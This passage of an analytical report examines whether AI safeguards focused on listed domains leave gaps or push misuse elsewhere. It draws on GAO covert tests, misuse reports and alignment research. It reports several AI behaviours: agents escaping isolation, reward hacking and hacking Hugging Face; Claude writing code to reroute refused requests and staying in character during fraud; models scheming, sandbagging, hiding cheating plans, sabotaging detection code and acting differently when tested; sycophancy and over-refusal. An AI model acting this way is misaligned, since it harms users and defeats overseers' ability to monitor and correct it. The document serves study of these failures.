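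Whether someone can find a near-equivalent outside the list depends on whether they want a result or a particular means. Most developers' lists cover hacking a power grid's control systems but not physically damaging its equipment, so someone who wants to black out a city could ask for help with the latter. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has no obvious unlisted alternative. Advice on explosives or fraud would also be of no use to someone with a fixed project, such as a virologist altering one particular virus.

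A chatbot user can switch domains more easily than a manufacturer can switch chemicals. A company that gives up BPA has to test a replacement and find a supplier for it, whereas the user only has to type a different question, because a single AI model covers many domains. But changing to another model is nearly as easy, and it lets the user keep the original plan. Some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them where the developer cannot monitor their use.

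Account bans can instead reduce misuse outside the listed domains, like the diffusion of benefits in crime prevention. A user banned for asking about viruses also loses that model's help with explosives, fraud and hacking. But the loss may be brief. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reselling service whose operator regained access within days of the company banning it in May 2026.

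### How protection differs by domain

All the main chatbots are trained to refuse dangerous requests. For biology, some developers also add a classifier, a separate system that reads the conversation and blocks it if the content falls into a forbidden class. Anthropic has put stronger safeguards on recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5. These safeguards restrict many biology questions that have both peaceful and hostile uses. Anthropic argues that developers should give the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Its most capable models also have special safeguards against cyberattacks.

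Outside testing has followed the same priorities. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI between May and August 2025 on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, focusing on biological misuse.

In most other domains, developers rely more on refusal training, a usage policy that forbids certain purposes, and investigators who look for violations and ban accounts. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing weapons of any kind, for example, but its investigators found six conventional-weapons cases in Yemen, Russia and China. Outlook Business' *Missile Development Meets Claude* (2026) reports that a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and that Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded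 a working weapon.

Fraud is especially hard to detect from the content of a conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

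Safeguards can also have gaps within a listed domain. Two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and other toxins, and the biology classifier did not act on most of their work. Anthropic had designed it only to keep novices from making known biological weapons capable of catastrophe, and these were new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. The molecules resemble the unlisted relatives of a restricted chemical. However, nothing suggests that the researchers chose them to avoid the classifier, and Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm.

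### The GAO tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots on two kinds of attack outside most developers' lists. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, and GAO released the report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November. The investigators used the consumer versions available at the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

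GAO chose the four platforms for their popularity, using survey and web-traffic data, and randomly assigned them to scenarios. It tested two on planning a mass-casualty attack with a conventional explosive device and two on planning a physical attack on the electrical grid to cause economic damage. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

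FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four platforms proposed a location in a major American city and three proposed a time. GAO checked the answers by doing its own research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, GAO's Kevin Walsh says that a bomb squad commander confirmed the explosive would detonate.

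GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety reasons, GAO did not test every instruction, and it did not try to predict whether a real attack would succeed.

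The study was also small. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators ran the experiment once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not rank the platforms. The safeguards failed in all four attempts, which shows that a determined investigator could get past them in spring 2026, but does not show how often an ordinary user would.

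Anthropic's more serious objection was that GAO had no baseline. It did not have a second team work on the same plans with only a search engine, so nobody can say how much the chatbots added. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope. If people could have produced the same plans about as quickly with a search engine, closing the gap would prevent little harm.

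OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. GAO's team had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and its own experience. GAO replied that its methodology gave more detail and that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack.

OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies, and said that Astra refused the requests that led to them. Astra generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO did not verify these results. Rerunning recorded requests is an easier test than a live investigation, in which a person can respond to a refusal by changing the next question.

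Three bad responses out of 325 is less than 1 per cent, which seems hard to reconcile with GAO's conclusion. This may be partly because OpenAI judged responses against its policies, while GAO judged the finished plan. An attacker can build a harmful plan largely from individually acceptable answers, so a developer that counts only policy violations will miss some of this misuse.

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and said it was still improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker is now called, said it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. It told GAO it had since improved every layer of its technology, including training its models to refuse requests with hidden criminal intent, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

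### Why this is a coverage gap

The GAO results are evidence of a coverage gap, because the platforms' safeguards did not prevent serious harm in domains that most lists leave out. They are not evidence of displacement, because GAO assigned the scenarios and no investigator switched to explosives after a biology classifier blocked them. The study also measured the platforms only once and involved no real offenders.

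GAO also did not test a biological or cyber scenario for comparison. Its investigators might have bypassed the safeguards in those scenarios too, in which case the weakness would have little to do with lists.

There is also evidence that chatbots could help with explosives before developers introduced their strongest biology safeguards. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in mid-2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bombing a sports venue, according to a Guardian report relayed in Reader.gr's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had released that model in April 2025, three months before it first applied its High safeguards for biology to a product. The tests left out the extra filters that protect the public version, so an ordinary user might not have obtained the same answers. GPT-4.1 also described how to use anthrax as a weapon, so the weakness extended to a listed domain.

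Real attackers have used AI in unlisted domains too. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen used it to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. To attribute such a case to displacement, investigators would need some sign that the attacker first sought help with a listed weapon, such as a record of refused requests.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so its estimate does not show how many of the images were made by altering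 a real person's photograph without consent.

In January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations.

The company's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but its safety framework dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sexualised images would also have failed OpenAI's severity test, because they can harm a very large number of people without causing death, injury or financial loss on the scale the test requires.

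Nothing suggests that safeguards in the listed domains pushed anyone towards making these images. More likely, people made them because X gave millions of users a free, easy-to-use editing tool with weak limits. Some users may have moved to Grok from "nudify" apps, which had offered the same service for years, but that would be a switch between tools for the same kind of harm.

The EU responded by adding to its list. Its 2026 amendments to the AI Act prohibit AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. It is too early to measure the effect, but researchers can look for displacement around that date, most plausibly to open-weight image models that people run on their own computers. Counting public posts on X would miss images made this way, so researchers would also need reports from victims, schools and the police.

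### Persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Tracked Categories in April 2025. Fourteen months later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

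The donations matter because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting differently. They also make the finding relevant to fraud, since a model that can raise money for a charity may be able to raise it for a swindler. But the experiment measured what the systems can do when researchers set them the task, not how often criminals or propagandists use them this way.

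If models are becoming more persuasive, fraud and propaganda may increase even if safeguards in biology and cybersecurity have no effect on them.

### What developers' misuse reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on the misuse they have found, and from the start of 2025 these reports covered harms outside the listed domains. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes users who appear to have worked on a surveillance operation and on anti-American propaganda. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presents ten cases, including covert influence campaigns, cyberattacks, a scam apparently run from Cambodia and deceptive employment schemes.

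Anthropic's August 2025 report gave more space to cybercrime. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) lists five main cases, including extortion, ransomware and North Korean workers who got jobs by fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, returned mostly to scams and propaganda. Its contents page lists eight case studies: four on covert influence operations, three on scams and one on the targeting of individuals.

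Anthropic's September 2026 report is much broader. It covers seven areas: influence operations (40 pages), cyber operations (37), surveillance (30), conventional weapons (18), biology (10), scams (4) and illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. To Anthropic's knowledge, the biological cases are the first that any private firm has made public.

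Anthropic's reports cannot show that stronger safeguards in biology displaced misuse to conventional weapons, although the weapons cases seem to have appeared just as those safeguards became stronger. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new and states that they are not typical, so the fact that scams get only four pages does not mean that they are rare. It also found several of the weapons cases through investigations aimed specifically at weapons development, so their number depends partly on how hard its staff looked.

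The timing also counts against displacement as the main explanation for unlisted misuse. OpenAI was already reporting misuse for propaganda and surveillance in February 2025, before Anthropic first applied its stricter biology safeguards in May and OpenAI applied its own in July. Most of the people in these reports, such as state propagandists and the drone builders in Russia, were also pursuing what they had wanted from the beginning and had not settled for it in place of a biological weapon.

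Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is one of the few published counts of AI misuse, and it covers a single listed domain. Showing whether the mix of misuse had changed would require comparable figures for fraud, propaganda and conventional weapons over the same months.

### Users who change model instead

The clearest evidence that AI safeguards displace users is a case in which biology requests were sent to other models. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company traced the request to a reselling platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's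 model when Claude would refuse them. After the ban, the developer extended the fallback to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. All the messages went to two of Anthropic's weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use the weaker ones, and that the weaker models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its safeguards as effective, and it does not report whether the researcher also used other companies' models.

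OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes similar behaviour in other domains, reporting that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several models. One likely Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. People also combine models because each is good at something different, so using several doesn't by itself show that safeguards drove anyone to another model. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies.

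For these users, the rival model is the near-equivalent substitute in the formula for total harm. Suppose a safeguard stops 90 per cent of a dangerous use and everyone it blocks switches to the rival model. If that model gives a tenth as much help, total harm falls by 81 per cent. If it is just as capable and has no comparable safeguard, total harm does not fall. The bird-flu case seems closer to the first outcome. The chikungunya case could be closer to the second, depending on how good the rival model was.

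### When a shift between domains is still a gain

Even if safeguards push some people from listed to unlisted domains, the result may be a large improvement, because developers chose the listed domains for their potential to cause mass casualties. Biological weapons are hard to make and conventional ones are easier, so a comparison of the harms also has to include the chance that each kind of attack succeeds.

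Suppose that an AI-assisted attempt at a biological weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and would kill 10,000 people, while an attempt with explosives has a 1 in 10 chance and would kill 20. The expected deaths per attempt are 10 and 2, so an attempt with explosives is a fifth as harmful on average. If safeguards stop 90 per cent of the biological attempts and 80 per cent of the people they stop turn to explosives, total expected deaths fall by 76 per cent. If the explosives instead work half the time, each attempt with them also causes 10 expected deaths, and the total falls by only 18 per cent.

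In both versions, the expected number of attacks that kill 10,000 people falls by 90 per cent. A developer that cares most about preventing the worst disasters, as OpenAI does, could reasonably accept the shift even when the average improves little. The policy would still lead to some deaths from explosives, and better safeguards against conventional attacks would reduce that number. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many blocked users turn to another kind of attack.

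### The data that would show displacement

To look for displacement, a developer would need to count misuse attempts in every domain, including attempts its models refused, for some months before and after introducing a safeguard. It would also have to keep the effort it puts into finding misuse constant, because a new team of fraud investigators can double the number of known fraud cases even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

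Following individual accounts would be more informative than comparing totals. Suppose that in the month before a developer turns on a biology classifier, 1,000 accounts make requests it would have blocked, and 10 of them ask for help with explosives within a week. In the month after, the classifier blocks 1,000 accounts, and 40 of them ask for help with explosives within a week. If nothing else changed, the classifier caused about 30 of the 1,000 blocked accounts to turn to explosives, an unlisted domain.

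Developers often put a new safeguard on their strongest model first, so users of older models can serve as a comparison group. If requests about explosives from similar users on an older model without the classifier rose from 10 to 20, interest was rising anyway, and the increase due to the classifier would be nearer 20 than 30. The comparison would be less reliable if blocked users moved to the older model, as the bird-flu researcher apparently did.

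The developers hold most of these records. Anthropic says that AI companies now see threats that governments and international bodies cannot. It has already made one count of the kind needed, searching 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and finding about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a regular count covering both listed and unlisted misuse.

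No company has complete information, though. Anthropic has no record of what a user does after leaving Claude for a competitor, and the competitor sees only a new customer. Some business customers pay for services that keep no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one of these to hide its content. Nobody has complete logs for open-weight models. Developers already share information about particular cases, so they could try to trace where blocked users went, within the limits of privacy law.

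Requests also measure only attempts. Police forces, banks and health agencies hold evidence of actual harm, but they often don't know whether an offender used AI. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that a lawmaker asked GAO in March to review what is known about how AI affects terrorists' abilities, and how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect terrorists' use of AI. The review could help connect the two kinds of record if GAO can obtain both the companies' counts of refused requests and the agencies' case files.

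## Model failures outside the listed domains

An AI model can cause harm without a malicious user. It may flatter someone into a bad decision, cheat on a task its developer set, or break into a computer it was not told to access. Some of these failures are coverage gaps, missing from a developer's list because nobody thought to test for them. Others might be displacement, where the developer trained the model against a named failure and the misbehaviour changed form. The best-known incidents mostly show coverage gaps. The evidence on displacement comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to avoid or exhibit one failure and then measure others.

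### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

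OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, though people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

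The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

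OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no measurement of it that could stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and promised to consider blocking launches over problems of behaviour and personality, even when they are hard to quantify.

Nothing suggests that safeguards against biological weapons or cyberattacks made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so this failure was a coverage gap. It came from a change that OpenAI made for another purpose and judged by its existing measures. The makers of hexane-based brake cleaner could have made the same mistake by checking their product only for cancer risk.

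### Testing for emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot in a way that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or daily life. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was researching the problem but had not yet made it part of its pre-release checks.

The problem became more visible in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. That month, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him away from people who could have helped.

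On 27 October 2025, six months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It had worked with mental-health clinicians to describe good and bad responses, and it graded models' answers in difficult conversations against those descriptions. By its own grading, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 per cent of the test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month.

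Emotional reliance did not become a Tracked Category, and it would probably fail the framework's tests for severity and immediacy. OpenAI instead added it to a separate list of ordinary safety tests. This shows that a developer can close a gap fairly quickly once it can measure the harm, although OpenAI did so after hundreds of millions of people had used the product.

### The Hugging Face incident

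In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and one another got out, found ways to communicate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack it.

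Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents that joined the exchange at the height of the attack nearly always joined the attack, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. The researchers had only six days on site and did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their account.

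OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misbehaviour:

- the agents looked for ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking;
- they kept going when a task seemed impossible;
- they communicated without permission;
- they took on goals from one another.

Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in finding solutions, because many had already obtained an answer and believed the scorer would reject it. The agents were wrong about the scorer, so the attack did not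 improve their results.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its internal messaging system. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had a monitor for its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before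 the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

### A safeguard that depended on an unlisted capability

The incident fell at least partly within the listed domains, since cybersecurity was a Tracked Category on OpenAI's list. But the list had a gap for a model that hacks on its own initiative, because long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, with no threshold.

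OpenAI had warned in its April 2025 framework that a model with both might get around the isolation and monitoring the company relied on, which would undermine its ability to track every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity.

The first test of this requirement came in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting the required misalignment safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI believed the model had not shown.

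On this reading, a required safeguard depended on a capability for which OpenAI had set no threshold, so outsiders could not tell when the safeguard became mandatory, and the company had no fixed point at which it had to act. Nolan (2026) reports, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that after the July attack Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the agents had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

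A threshold for autonomy might have forced OpenAI to answer that question earlier, but it would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, and the framework did not make clear whether a safety test counted as large-scale internal use. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's products already had much of the protection that was missing from its tests.

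California's SB 53 had a similar gap. It names cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only those that could cause catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

Blocking simple ways of cheating may also have favoured more elaborate ones during training. OpenAI had put considerable effort into finding and blocking its models' ways of cheating, and most of those it had found were simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, more elaborate cheating became more common. OpenAI attributes the change to the models' growing ability, and nobody can separate the two explanations without a similar model trained with the simple methods left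 open.

### Training against deception

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of principles against covert action and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They defined covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task.

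The researchers then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training examples and covered several kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, so the improvement extended beyond the situations used in training.

However, the possibility of being tested also came up more often in the trained models' reasoning. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats a request as coming from a real user.

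The real split between tests a trained model recognises and those it doesn't is unknown, but suppose it recognises 80 per cent of them and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 2 per cent of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.4 per cent, while the rate in real use that the model does not mistake for a test would be 2 per cent. That is five times the test result, though still far below the original 13 per cent.

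Other OpenAI research found that penalising a model for visible plans to cheat can teach it to hide the plans and go on cheating.

### Fixing ten failures at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured side effects more broadly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test ways of training other models to behave better. In the main experiments, each team of agents worked on one of ten failures, such as sycophancy, deception or reward hacking. For all ten, the leading method also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

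The single-failure experiments did not test whether a method that reduced sycophancy, for instance, made deception worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen without affecting the score. They cite earlier work on consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however a user frames the question. This training can reduce sycophancy but can also reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

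They therefore ran two further experiments, each with twelve agents working for a week to improve a larger model on ten kinds of failure together. This list was somewhat different and included emotional reliance. An automated auditor held 548 difficult conversations with each trained version. If a version improved on *k* of the ten failures, and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the percentages of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each, its score was

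(*k*/10) × (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

A version that closed half the gap on one failure and none of the gap on the others would score 5, while one that closed a fifth of the gap on all ten would score 20. The formula rewards broad improvement, and the researchers also rejected any version that became significantly worse on any failure.

In the first experiment, 116 of 340 versions improved on all ten failures, and in the second, 141 of 227 did. Small losses were common, most often in harmful uplift (giving users dangerous help), which got worse in 135 versions in the first experiment and 51 in the second. But the rule against significant losses rejected only two versions, both in the first experiment.

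The main side effect was refusal of harmless requests. In the first experiment, the best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another version scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that experiment and 84 of the 90 in the second.

These results show that researchers can reduce many failures together when they measure all of them and reject versions that reduce one but worsen another. The results do not show what happens to failures outside the ten. Chen and colleagues say that their agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark.

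They also found that training a model against one benchmark for a failure can reduce the failure on that benchmark but not on others. One team tried to stop models from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the text they process, using only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second one that the agents had not used. On a third, the model became worse than before training. Three teams each trained against a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their models improved on that benchmark but, on average, hardly at all on the others.

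### When one bad habit spreads

Other experiments work in the opposite direction, by teaching a model one narrow kind of misbehaviour and checking for others. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

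A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025 from experiments with its own training tasks. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where such cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways that nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write code for detecting cheating, for example, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

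Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in more complex programming work. A developer that tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was solved. The misbehaviour in programming existed before the safety training, which did not cover that kind of work.

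Two other remedies worked better. Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated in almost every task, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Like Betley's control experiment, this suggests that the effect of a behaviour depends partly on whether the training presents it as wrongdoing.

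When failures are linked, fixing one can also reduce others, just as preventing crime on one street sometimes reduces it on neighbouring streets. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment.

### Why some fixes spread and others do not

Two of the conditions for displacement in chemicals help to explain these results. Demand remains when training still rewards the outcome of the bad behaviour. If a model loses points for writing down a plan to cheat but still gains them when the cheat succeeds, training favours concealing the plan. A near-equivalent exists when the model can satisfy the measure more easily than by behaving better, for instance by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues blocked that route by checking for it, and the remaining scores were lower.

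A fix seems more likely to generalise when training covers several versions of a failure and changes something they have in common. In the anti-scheming study, the effects of training on general principles carried over to many new situations. By contrast, training on one benchmark or on conversations alone left similar failures in place elsewhere. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may appear to have learned a general rule when it has partly learned to recognise tests, so broad testing alone cannot show that the fix has generalised.

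The experiments differ too much to show how often each outcome occurs. Betley's and Anthropic's studies deliberately created misbehaviour, while most of the models in Chen's study were much smaller than commercial models. Chen and colleagues did repeat the joint approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Their best result was 65 per cent on their safety measure, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. They did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Cheating became more common during that kind of training in the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

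## AI safeguards that do not depend on a list of domains

If a developer's strongest safeguards start only when a model crosses a threshold in a named domain, protection is weaker against harms that nobody has named. The developer can also search for unfamiliar risks, apply safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of general ability, or set rules for how a model behaves on every task. Developers and lawmakers have tried or proposed all three, and have faced many of the same difficulties as chemical regulators who tried to move beyond lists.

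### Searching for unnamed risks

OpenAI (2023) called its first list of four tracked categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and planned a workstream on "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks it had not yet identified. Staff would follow new research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's products and keep assessing whether the framework needed another category. OpenAI would define risk levels for any new category, and the framework's limits on developing and releasing models would then apply to it.

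A search like this could find a danger before anybody has written a test for it. But nothing in particular triggers the search, and its success is hard to judge, because a team could report no new risks whether or not it had looked thoroughly.

OpenAI seems to have put less emphasis on the search for unknown risks in its April 2025 framework. It introduced Research Categories instead, where staff can put only risks they already suspect. None of the twelve developers that SaferAI scored later that year did well on unknown risks.

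The 2025 tracked list added no new subject, since AI self-improvement had been part of the old model autonomy category. Two of the Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, had no category of their own in 2023. The search may have led OpenAI to add them, but OpenAI attributes its changes only in general terms to its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act must make a similar search. Beyond the four named risks, they must consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. If a company finds another systemic risk, it must analyse that risk, decide how much of it is acceptable and apply safeguards, as it does for the named four. Emotional reliance on chatbots, which OpenAI does not track, could qualify as a systemic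 risk if it damaged public health on a large scale.

The AI Act limits this search by defining a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Sexualised images of the kind Grok produced might not count, because much weaker image tools can also make them. Companies send their findings to the European Commission's AI Office but only sometimes have to publish even a summary, so outsiders may not learn of a new risk. The legal framework OpenAI published in May 2026 added no fifth risk, whether or not the company's own search had found one.

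The company looking for a hazard would be worse off if it found one, as it would under the EU's requirement that companies classify their own chemicals.

### Learning from incidents

There is clearer evidence that public incidents have led to new categories than that open-ended searches have. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began testing for sycophancy before releases, and after the Grok scandal, the EU banned AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images. In both cases, the product had already reached a very large number of people.

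A developer can learn the same lesson with less risk by watching a small group of users first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use inside the company of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new types of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It did not add a Tracked Category, but the episode shows how a developer can discover a gap it had not predicted.

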